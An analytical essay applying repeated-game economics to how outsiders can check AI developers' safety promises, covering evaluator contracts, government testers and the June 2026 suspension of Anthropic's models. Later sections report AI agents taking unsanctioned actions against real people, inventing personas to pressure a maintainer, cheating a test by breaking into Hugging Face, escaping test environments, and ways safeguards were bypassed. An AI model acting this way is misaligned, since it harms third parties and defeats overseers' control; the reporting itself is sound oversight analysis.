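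In theory, players must react more strongly to less accurate signals to sustain cooperation, because cheating changes those signals less often. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the other's by 1.2. The chance of cooperating must then be 23 percentage points lower after a bad signal than after a good one if signals are 90% accurate, but 93 points lower if they are 60% accurate. The subjects instead reacted less to the less accurate signals. Cooperation therefore earned more than defection when signals were accurate, and less when they were not. Customers would make the same mistake if they ignored vague rumours about a developer.

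Another experimental study, *Private Monitoring Revisited*, finds that public signals produce more cooperation than private ones only when cooperating is costly and brings too little benefit. Many safety promises probably meet these conditions for the developer, which pays for the tests while much of the benefit goes to other people.

These experiments mostly concern two players who can each punish the other without help, so they are a better guide to a government facing one developer than to a boycott. Aoyagi and colleagues also discuss experiments by Duffy and Ochs, who rematched subjects with new partners within small groups, so that subjects saw only their own dealings. In theory, players in such a group can deter cheating by defecting against everyone once they have met a cheat. Aoyagi and colleagues report that the subjects could not sustain cooperation even in groups small enough for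 this threat to work.

Companies with a lot of money at stake don't seem to rely on silent strategies either. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research by Harrington and Skrzypacz on illegal cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins. The cartels' members could not easily observe each other's prices, and they went to great lengths to share sales figures, even though this made the cartels harder to hide from the authorities.

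### Resignations and exits

An informed party that is not allowed to speak can still do something that everyone sees. Suppose the head of a developer's safety team resigns without giving a reason. Responders all learn of it at the same time, so they can agree to treat it as a warning without knowing what the person saw.

A resignation is usually a weak signal, because people leave jobs for many reasons. Suppose a safety lead resigns after 30% of breaches and after 10% of compliant releases. If responders initially put the chance of a breach at 10%, a resignation should raise their estimate to 25%. Cheating raises the chance of a resignation by only 20 percentage points, so a sanction that follows every resignation must cost the developer at least $5 for every dollar it saves by cheating. The five buyers' $100 million boycott would cost only $3.33 per dollar saved, so it would not deter the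 developer, and it would also punish 10% of compliant releases.

Several resignations are stronger evidence than one, and three independent ones would raise the chance of a breach from 10% to 75%. But departures from one team are seldom independent, since a rival may hire several colleagues at once or a reorganisation may annoy all of them. A developer can also weaken the signal by paying worried employees enough to stay. OpenAI's leaders replied publicly to Leike, but he had explained why he left, and they would have had much less to answer if he had left silently.

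Resigning also ends the informed party's access, so someone who leaves over one breach will not see the next. The colleagues who remain may be the ones who worry least.

An evaluator that stops working with a developer sends a similar signal, but only if outsiders knew it was there. METR's place inside Anthropic is public, so people would notice if it left. They might still not know whether it had found a problem, run out of money or reached the end of its contract. A silent-exit clause removes the signal by letting a developer leave an evaluation partway without the public being told.

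Evaluators could give their silence an agreed meaning. Some internet companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret government order, and stop publishing it if they receive one. An evaluator could likewise post a monthly statement that it still has the access it was promised. But the developer would have to agree to this in the contract, and a developer that wants to keep problems private has a strong reason to refuse.

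### When a missing report is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out why silence might reveal almost as much as a report. Suppose everyone knows that a developer has tested its model and received a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The developer may publish the score or withhold it, but cannot fake it.

If buyers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer with more than 50 will publish. The average among the silent developers then falls to 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average drops to 12.5, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. If unravelling worked for safety promises, buyers could treat every missing report as proof of the worst result, and nobody would have to break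 a confidentiality agreement.

The argument depends on everyone knowing that the developer has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if it may not have one, developers with low scores can hide among untested ones, because buyers cannot tell whether a silent developer is hiding a bad score or never ran the test. The table applies this to the same example, assuming that untested models would score 50 on average and that developers don't choose whether to test.

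| Chance that the test took place | Tested developers that stay silent | Score that buyers infer from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Almost none | 0 |
| 99% | 9% | 9 |
| 90% | 24% | 24 |
| 50% | 41% | 41 |

Even a 1% doubt about whether a developer was tested lets one tested developer in eleven hide its result. If the doubt is 50%, a developer whose model scored 5 does as well by staying silent as if it had scored 41. Hiding is even easier in practice because developers often decide whether to run a test, so they can test in private and publish only the results they like.

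Outsiders often have this doubt about AI models. A buyer cannot tell from CAISI's announcement that it has completed more than 40 evaluations whether a particular model was among them. The American framework for testing the most capable models is secret, so outsiders do not know which reports to expect.

Unravelling also fails when publication carries its own risks. Buyers cannot infer poor security from the silence of the 11 companies that scored zero on protecting their model weights, because publishing the details could help a thief.

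A developer can remove some of the doubt by promising to publish a report with every major release. A missing report is then a breach that all responders can see. But the developer can still leave its worst test result out of the report, and outsiders who never knew about that test will not notice.

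## How much do the informed parties need to say?

Suppose the five buyers can talk to each other. After each release, they all publicly announce either "warning" or "none" at the same moment, and they agree to boycott the developer if at least three announce a warning. Everyone hears the same five announcements, so even a buyer that saw nothing odd will join the boycott, because it knows the other four will too.

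If the buyers truthfully announce what they saw, a boycott follows 68% of breaches and 0.1% of compliant releases. To deter a breach, the boycott must cost the developer about $1.47 for every dollar the breach saves, before any discounting for delay. For the $30 million saving, that is about $44 million, or less than $9 million from each of the five buyers. An informed party acting alone on the same kind of evidence had to inflict $55 million.

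The buyers could also boycott after two warnings. The loss needed would then fall to $1.12 per dollar saved, but an honest developer would face a boycott after one release in 44 instead of one in about 860.

Talking helps here because the buyers' evidence is private. Awaya and Krishna (2019) point out in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* that when everyone already sees the same signals, adding public messages doesn't change which outcomes the parties can sustain.

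### Why would anyone tell the truth?

Economists call such announcements cheap talk, because they are free to make and nobody can verify them. Each of the five buyers gains $1 million from a successful boycott, so each would announce a warning whatever it saw. The developer then faces a boycott whether or not it runs its tests, so it skips them. If a boycott instead left the buyers worse off, they would all announce "none", and the developer would again skip its tests.

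Aoyagi (2005), in *Collusion through mediated communication in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring*, states the general condition for honesty, which is that a party's future payoff must either not depend on its own report or also depend on other parties' reports. Otherwise the party will always make whichever report gives it the highest payoff.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring*, make payoffs depend on other parties' reports. They prove that if at least two others observe each player and can publicly announce what they saw, very patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, explains that the observers are honest because both see exactly what the player did and face severe punishment if their reports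 differ.

Suppose two evaluators can each see for certain whether a developer ran its tests. The scheme would work like this:

1. Both evaluators announce "ran" or "skipped" at the same moment.
2. If both announce "skipped", the responders punish the developer.
3. If both announce "ran", nothing happens.
4. If they disagree, the responders punish both evaluators, because they can't tell which one lied.

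An evaluator that expects the other to tell the truth will tell the truth too, because a lie would make their reports disagree. Each has to report without seeing the other's answer, since an evaluator that reported second could copy the first. The scheme also has a bad equilibrium. If each evaluator expects the other to announce "ran" whatever happened, each is safest announcing "ran" as well. Comparing reports also wouldn't expose two evaluators who had agreed to lie.

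When there is only one observer, its report can't be checked against another's. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studies players who interact only with their neighbours, some of whom have a single neighbour. When that neighbour accuses such a player of cheating, the others may be unable to tell whether the accusation is true, so they punish both the accuser and the accused. The neighbour still reports honestly because a player who cheated is supposed to confess if its neighbour covers for it, which is a lot to expect of a developer.

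### When the evidence is noisy

Ben-Porath and Kahneman assume that observers see everything perfectly. Suppose instead that the two evaluators have the same kind of imperfect evidence as the buyers, and both expect the developer to have run its tests. An evaluator that sees a warning dismisses it as a false alarm, as a buyer would, and puts the chance that the other evaluator also saw one at 5%. Announcing the warning would almost certainly lead to a disagreement, so the evaluator announces "none". The developer can predict this and skip its tests. Aoyagi describes this failure, which is the same problem the five buyers had, now at the reporting stage.

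Aoyagi's remedy is a mediator who gives the players secret instructions and collects their reports in private. The mediator occasionally tells a player to cheat, then checks the reports about that player against the instruction rather than against each other, so an observer who sees a bad signal can no longer assume that it is an error. With the buyers' evidence, a warned observer would think an instructed breach more likely than a false alarm if more than one case in 13 were an instructed breach.

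A testing body could plant known faults in some of the material that evaluators review, and judge the evaluators by whether they report them. Nobody should tell a developer to skip real safety tests for this purpose. Aoyagi's proof assumes that the observers' signals, when combined, reveal each player's conduct almost perfectly, and it leaves out the mediator's own incentives.

Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, instead make each player's payoff independent of its own report, so no player can gain by lying. They prove folk theorems in which players voluntarily report what they have observed. According to Obara, the punishment in their construction can be a transfer from one player to another, and its size depends only on what the remaining players report.

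The five buyers could copy this by replacing the boycott with payments. Suppose the developer owes each buyer $7.5 million if at least two of the other four announce a warning. A buyer's announcement then affects the others' payments but never its own. Each payment falls due after 82% of breaches and 1.4% of compliant releases. Skipping the tests raises the developer's expected payments by about $30.3 million, slightly more than the developer saves by skipping them. False alarms cost an honest developer about half a million dollars per release on average.

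This method needs at least three players because when money moves between two of them, a third has to report on those two. The others must also be able to tell which player cheated. If someone steals a model's weights, for example, outsiders may not know whether the developer or its cloud provider was careless, so they won't know who should pay.

The five buyers also do equally well by lying or telling the truth, so a small favour or threat from the developer could lead them to lie. Obara makes honesty strictly better when the players' evidence is correlated, because a lie then looks odd beside the other reports and is punished. In *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998), players delay revealing their observations, so they judge each other on a longer record and lose less through punishments.

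Reporters also have less reason to lie when each report has less effect on the verdict. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, in *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, use a majority rule to combine many private reports into one public verdict, and occasionally scrutinize one reporter. With five buyers, one buyer's announcement changes the verdict only if exactly two of the other four announce a warning, which happens after 1.35% of compliant releases. A buyer that would gain $1 million from a boycott therefore expects to gain only about $13,500 by inventing a warning, so a small expected penalty would keep it honest. But the method requires each reporter's evidence to change its estimate of the verdict by much more than its own report can change the verdict. The five buyers don't meet this condition because their warnings are independent.

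### When the parties cannot do without messages

These results show that messages can be enough for cooperation, but not that they are necessary. Sugaya's general theorem showed that very patient players can often cooperate without them. Awaya and Krishna ask what players can achieve at a fixed level of patience.

Their simplest example uses the partnership game, in which each partner earns 2 if both work. Each partner privately sees a red or blue signal, and each colour appears half the time whatever anyone does. If both partners work, their colours nearly always match, but if either shirks, they match only half the time.

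A partner's own colour gives no information about the other's effort, so without messages both partners always shirk, however patient they are. Suppose they announce their colours after each period and keep working as long as the colours have always matched. Shirking then has a 50% chance of ending the cooperation, whatever colour the shirking partner announces. A partner who works but lies about its colour almost certainly ends it. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the colours differ in 1% of periods when both partners work and report honestly, each earns about 1.83 per period.

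Awaya and Krishna's theorem covers games with any number of players. For a fixed, high discount factor, players who exchange messages can reach better outcomes than any equilibrium without messages allows, if two conditions hold. Each player's private signals must be poor evidence of the others' conduct, and the players' signals must be strongly correlated when everyone cooperates and less correlated when someone does not.

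In another of their examples, the discount factor is 0.8. Honest partners' signals disagree 2% of the time, and shirking shifts the probabilities of the other partner's signals by only 2 percentage points. Without messages, partners who earn the same amount can each earn at most 0.768 per period. With messages, each can earn 1.887 in equilibrium. But the upper limit without messages rises quickly with patience. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is 1.94, which is too close to the full 2 to prove that the partners need to talk.

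The condition on correlation is necessary. Awaya and Krishna reverse the example so that the partners' signals match closely only if both shirk. Talking then doesn't help, because a shirker can announce a colour at random and its reports will look exactly like an honest partner's.

Comparing the results of two evaluators who test a model before release could show whether the developer gave them different versions. If both get the model the developer will actually release, their results should match closely. If each gets a version adjusted to do well on that evaluator's tests, each set of results may look fine alone, and only a comparison will show the difference. If both get the same adjusted version, their results will agree and the comparison won't expose the adjustment.

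### What this implies for people under contract

None of these economists was writing about AI evaluators, and their models contain no nondisclosure agreements. The discussion below is inference from their results, and its numbers are invented.

The five buyers might not be allowed to hold their vote. Awaya and Krishna note that antitrust laws in many countries prohibit or restrict communication among firms, and competitors that agree on when to abandon a supplier could well face legal trouble. Informed parties could speak instead. They usually have better evidence than the buyers, and responders only need to hear the same thing at the same time.

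The informed parties may not have to say much. In the five-buyer example, each buyer reveals one of two words and keeps the evidence private. An evaluator could likewise publish "kept", "not kept" or "could not determine" for each commitment it reviewed, without revealing a model's architecture or a way round its safeguards. The question has to be precise and settled in advance, because a one-word answer can show whether a developer ran a promised test before release but not whether it behaves responsibly. Without the "could not determine" option, an evaluator that had four days with a model would have to clear the developer or accuse it on thin evidence.

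A trusted intermediary could also collect the reports and publish only the total. Aoyagi cites research by Doyle and Snyder on a trade journal that did something like this for the four big American carmakers between 1965 and 1995. The journal privately asked each company for its production plans up to six months ahead, published them, and then asked for revisions. A total would not identify the people who reported a breach, although a developer could probably guess who they were if only two or three people knew about it.

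If a contract bars the evaluator from giving even a verdict, the evaluator might still be able to say that something is missing from its report. Suppose developers remove material from the report after 80% of breaches and 20% of compliant releases. Responders who put the chance of a breach at 10% should raise it to 31% when the evaluator says something is missing. To deter breaches, a sanction imposed after every such statement would have to cost the developer $1.67 for each dollar a breach saves, and it would also fall on one in five compliant releases. If cautious lawyers remove something from 60% of reports on compliant releases, the statement raises the estimate to only 13%, and the sanction must cost $5 per dollar saved.

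A more useful flag would state that the missing material is relevant to whether the developer kept its commitment, so routine deletions of trade secrets would not trigger it. Before the evaluation, the developer would need to give the evaluator the right to publish this flag, because a developer with something to hide would be unlikely to agree afterwards.

A second observer adds more than a longer report from the first. One warning like the buyers' raises the estimated probability of a breach from 10% to 57%, and two independent warnings raise it to 94%. If the second observer only repeats what the first one told it, the estimate stays at 57%. The observers should therefore gather their evidence separately, but they must answer the same question or neither can contradict the other. A government tester that only measured a model's capabilities cannot confirm or refute an employee's claim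 that managers cancelled a test.

One observer per player may still be enough in theory. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) proves a folk theorem with public messages that requires, for each player, only one other player whose signals statistically distinguish the first player's possible actions. However, the players must be very patient, and Sugaya notes that it is hard to make them tell the truth because there is no precise evidence when someone lies.

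Observers who gain from a favourable report are a more serious problem. An evaluator may want access to the next model, and an employee may own shares that would fall in value if the developer were sanctioned. The table shows how the five-party vote, with a threshold of three warnings, performs if some observers ignore their evidence.

| How the five parties report | Sanction after a breach | Sanction after compliance | Loss needed per dollar saved |
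|---|---|---|---|
| All truthfully | 68% | 0.1% | $1.47 |
| One always reports "none" | 48% | 0.05% | $2.11 |
| Two always report "none" | 22% | 0.01% | $4.63 |
| Three always report "none" | 0% | 0% | No loss is enough |
| One always reports "warning" | 82% | 1.4% | $1.24 |
| Three always report "warning" | 100% | 100% | No loss is enough |

The buyers' $100 million boycott, at $3.33 per dollar saved, would still deter a breach if one of the five reporters always reported "none", but not if two did. A reporter that always raises the alarm, perhaps because it works for a rival, slightly strengthens deterrence, but honest developers then suffer about 12 times as many sanctions.

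Comparing reports may not solve this problem either. Suppose the developer will give each of two evaluators a further contract worth $2 million in return for a favourable report. Even if one evaluator is sure that the other will tell the truth, it will report a breach it knows about only if being contradicted would cost it more than $2 million. If both give the same false report, neither is contradicted and both get the contract, so they do better than if both had told the truth. A second evaluator that the developer chooses and pays may therefore add very little.

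Kandori and Matsushima's approach suggests separating an evaluator's rewards from its findings. The evaluator's fee and access to later models could be fixed before it starts work, and someone other than the developer could choose the evaluator. The arrangement would have to cover future contracts too, because an evaluator with a fixed fee may still soften its verdict in the hope of being hired again.

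## What do government testers learn, and what can they do with it?

Government testers don't rely on fees from developers, so they have less reason than contracted evaluators to soften their findings. But they still depend on developers to give them access voluntarily.

### What CAISI's agreements cover

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first American testing agreements in August 2024, with the body that is now CAISI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Three more companies joined in May 2026, so five developers now take part.

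Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, because ordinary versions refuse many dangerous requests and testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have helped. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, some of which can take place in classified settings. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a UK government paper, explains that this kind of secrecy is needed because evaluations that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

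The testers mostly learn about the model, but they can also learn something about the developer. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes earlier work in which Anthropic and CAISI found that users could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had reviewed the request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic then patched the weaknesses. If Anthropic had ignored them and released the model anyway, CAISI could have found out by testing the released version, while customers would have seen nothing unusual.

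CAISI's May announcement contains no contract terms, no list of the models CAISI has tested and no results. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI has published some evaluations, including one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also lists three joint evaluations with its American counterpart, covering an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. DeepSeek and the maker of Kimi publish their models' weights, so CAISI can test these models without permission. It has to be more careful with American developers, because they can stop sending it their unreleased models.

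### What the UK institute publishes

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, AISI says it aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It also shares its findings with companies, national security partners and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

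This rule leaves the choice to AISI, so outsiders can learn little from its silence about a model. AISI also says that its tests are not safety certificates and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

Within these limits, AISI publishes a good deal about named models from its partners. In 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in August it published an account of an accident in its own tests.

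AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that on 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been running seven models on simulated computer networks, where each AI agent had to solve a hacking challenge. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

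In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

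AISI was candid that some of the task instructions were wrong and led agents to believe they could not succeed without breaking the rules, and that nobody was watching the runs as they happened. Before publishing, it told GitHub, where much of this took place, and it planned to have METR review the incident. In October it posted about its security changes and why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

A government body can therefore publish an embarrassing finding about its partners' models, naming them, within about a month. But AISI had removed the filters itself, and it cautions that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Its report is evidence about two models and does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI broke a promise.

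OpenAI had publicly claimed in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". In its next result, on 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Both claims can be true. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's comparison came from 54,218 simulated coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. OpenAI measured how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work, while AISI gave it an opportunity to attack and counted how often it did. A customer who read only OpenAI's report would have no reason to expect AISI's result.

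### A tester whose government can punish

Neither AISI (techUK, 2024) nor CAISI is a regulator. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports, and CAISI's findings can reach officials who buy AI models. The American government can therefore punish a developer on its own, which no single one of the five buyers can do.

The Trump administration has used several of these powers on AI developers. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers it considers a danger to national security, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The label therefore penalized Anthropic for keeping one of its own limits. SecureWorld reports that a federal judge later called it "Orwellian".

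Officials can also simply ask a developer to limit a release. In June another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the general public. Anthropic says that the US government and AISI helped test Fable's safeguards beforehand. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company who said that the government had approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House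 ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said only that the government had not objected.

Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards. At least five other companies also called. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take them down, citing only a "national security threat".

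That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. He did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

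Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after he imposed them.

The Amazon report was the only technical evidence that became public, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the researchers had prompted the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tested could write the same code.

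Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. But Anthropic had given her the report. The company's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), was also incomplete, because it mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and not the code that exploited one of them.

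The administration's account is much less detailed. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, denied that the order had been based on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the office that assesses models. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, a step the procedure did not require.

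CAISI's own view is therefore the most important missing information. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. Officials might still have reasoned that even strong safeguards weren't enough for a model this capable. Outsiders can't tell, because they have only Anthropic's description of what CAISI concluded.

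| Question about the order | What became public | What outsiders would need to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| What had the researchers found? | Anthropic's description and the opinion of an expert to whom it gave the report | The government's own technical assessment |
| What did officials fear? | That military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get the models | Evidence that such users had access or were likely to get it |
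| Why only these two models? | An official's remark about a "bar"; Anthropic's finding that weaker models did the same things | A definition of the bar and tests of other models against it |
| Why did the controls end? | Anthropic's new classifier, and Lutnick's statement that his department had evaluated the risks | CAISI's results and the standard that Anthropic had to meet |

The law did not set a clear standard either. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown calls the use of export law on an AI model novel and notes that the department had for years told companies that remote access to software was not an export. By the end of June, one of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order.

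*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, sets out 12 questions that four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick on 18 June. The members asked for the evaluations behind the decision, the criteria for lifting it and whether other models had the same ability. Without answers, outsiders could not judge whether the action was justified, though they could see that the process was hasty and opaque.

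The order changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. The unilateral sanction thus gave the government more private knowledge, but none of these promises gives the public a right to see what the testers find.

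The effect on other developers is harder to predict. Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 for testing and given notice of the release, but neither step protected it. Other companies might respond by sharing less. But Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process, so refusing to share is risky too.

### Secret evidence and arbitrary sanctions

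A government that can punish a company on evidence nobody else sees can also punish a company it dislikes and say the reason is secret. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months before the order. SecureWorld reports that CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

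Lutnick's public statements do not make clear whether Anthropic fixed a dangerous flaw or just became more obedient to the government. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). In September he told Axios that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side", according to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Two days later, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk.

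The case for retaliation is circumstantial, though. The complaint came from Amazon and other companies, and Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, had little to gain from a political vendetta against it. The government also backed down within three weeks, after Anthropic had changed the safeguard in question. If it had simply wanted to hurt the company, it could have kept the controls in place.

Suspicion of favouritism is enough to weaken deterrence, as the invented numbers from the five-buyer example illustrate. If a government gets a warning after 60% of breaches and 5% of compliant releases, and punishes only when warned, then to deter a breach the punishment must cost the developer about $1.80 for every dollar the breach saves.

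If the government also punishes a developer it dislikes 30% of the time when there is no warning, that developer faces punishment after 72% of breaches and 33.5% of compliant releases. Keeping its promises now protects it less, so to deter a breach, the punishment must cost the developer $2.60 for every dollar it would save by breaking them. If officials instead ignore half of the warnings about a developer they favor, the punishment must cost about $3.60 per dollar saved.

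Other responders also learn less from a biased government's actions. If they initially put the chance of a breach at 10%, a sanction from the impartial government should raise their estimate to 57%, which would give customers and investors good reason to react. A sanction from the biased one should raise it only to 19%. After the June order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly took Anthropic's side, so the order did not persuade them that the company had been careless.

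Governments have good reasons to act on evidence they can't publish. A public hearing before every order could reveal a bypass to attackers while it still worked. Bank supervisors also rely on confidential findings.

But this defence covers only the details of the bypass. Without helping hackers, the department could have told Congress when officials first raised their concern with Anthropic, which criteria they applied and what the company had to do to get the order lifted. For anything more sensitive, the four members suggested a classified meeting. Judges can also read secret evidence. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October 2026 would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge if it wanted to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

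Secrecy also becomes less necessary over time. By 30 June Anthropic had blocked the technique almost completely, and by its account other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass. The government could then have published its assessment at little risk, much as AISI published its incident report after stopping the tests and warning GitHub.

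## What may contracted evaluators publish?

A contracted evaluator can publish only what its agreement with the developer allows, and some of the earliest agreements gave evaluators no right to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, largely decides which of its results to publish.

In early 2023 METR, then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later asked people not to call these tests audits. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, without "any right or responsibility to disclose our findings" outside the two companies, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release. METR could not fine-tune GPT-4. Fine-tuning, or further training on particular tasks, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. METR also never saw the final version, which had improved on some of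 the weaknesses that limited the earlier ones.

METR did publish a report on the two models in March 2023, but under those terms it needed the companies' consent. A favourable report is still informative when the developer could have blocked it, because an honest evaluator that had found a problem would not have written it. But developers may block unfavourable reports, and outsiders can't know whether any exist.

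### The 2026 pilot, clause by clause

By 2026 the terms had improved. In February and March METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether their internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw reasoning text, and told METR how staff used and monitored such models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

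METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes the terms under which METR wrote it. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose in the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response, but they had no right to approve the text. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

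Each company could therefore decide which of its non-public information METR published, but it did not control METR's conclusions. METR could base those on everything it had seen, including evidence it could not show readers.

Each company also had the right to withdraw for any reason, without the public finding out, until it cleared its first non-public fact for publication. The private reports came before that point, so a company could read METR's findings and then leave. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and dropped out.

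How much readers can infer from a missing report depends on whether they know the company joined the pilot. Suppose, using the invented numbers from the five-buyer example, that a private report contains a warning after 60% of breaches and 5% of compliant releases, and that the company leaves the pilot whenever its report contains a warning. Readers initially put the chance of a breach at 10%. If they know that the company joined, a missing report should raise their estimate to 57%, the same as the warning itself would have, so leaving gives the company very little protection. If they know only that about half of all companies join, a missing report should raise their estimate to 14%.

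Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to mention this only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It opens the report with a redaction statement, which assures readers that companies removed nothing important to those conclusions except what METR notes in the text. METR admits that this was a subjective judgement, and that it did not note the removal of some interesting details supporting its main claims.

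A rule like this stops routine deletions of trade secrets from looking suspicious. But METR judges relevance by its own question, which was about rogue agents. A customer who cares about another promise, such as the security of model weights, can't conclude from the statement that companies removed nothing relevant to that promise.

METR also says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the silent-exit clause and its choice of which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

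Careful writers drop weak claims, but this becomes a problem if an evaluator sets a higher bar for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, which readers cannot check. Two independent warnings are also much stronger evidence than one, so if two evaluators each omit a warning they could not defend on its own, nobody can combine them. Customers choosing between developers most need a comparison of them.

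### The dispute over editorial control

Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 increased the pressure for outside review. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised outside evaluators "editorial independence".

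Reuters reported in October, however, that in private negotiations both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one of them.

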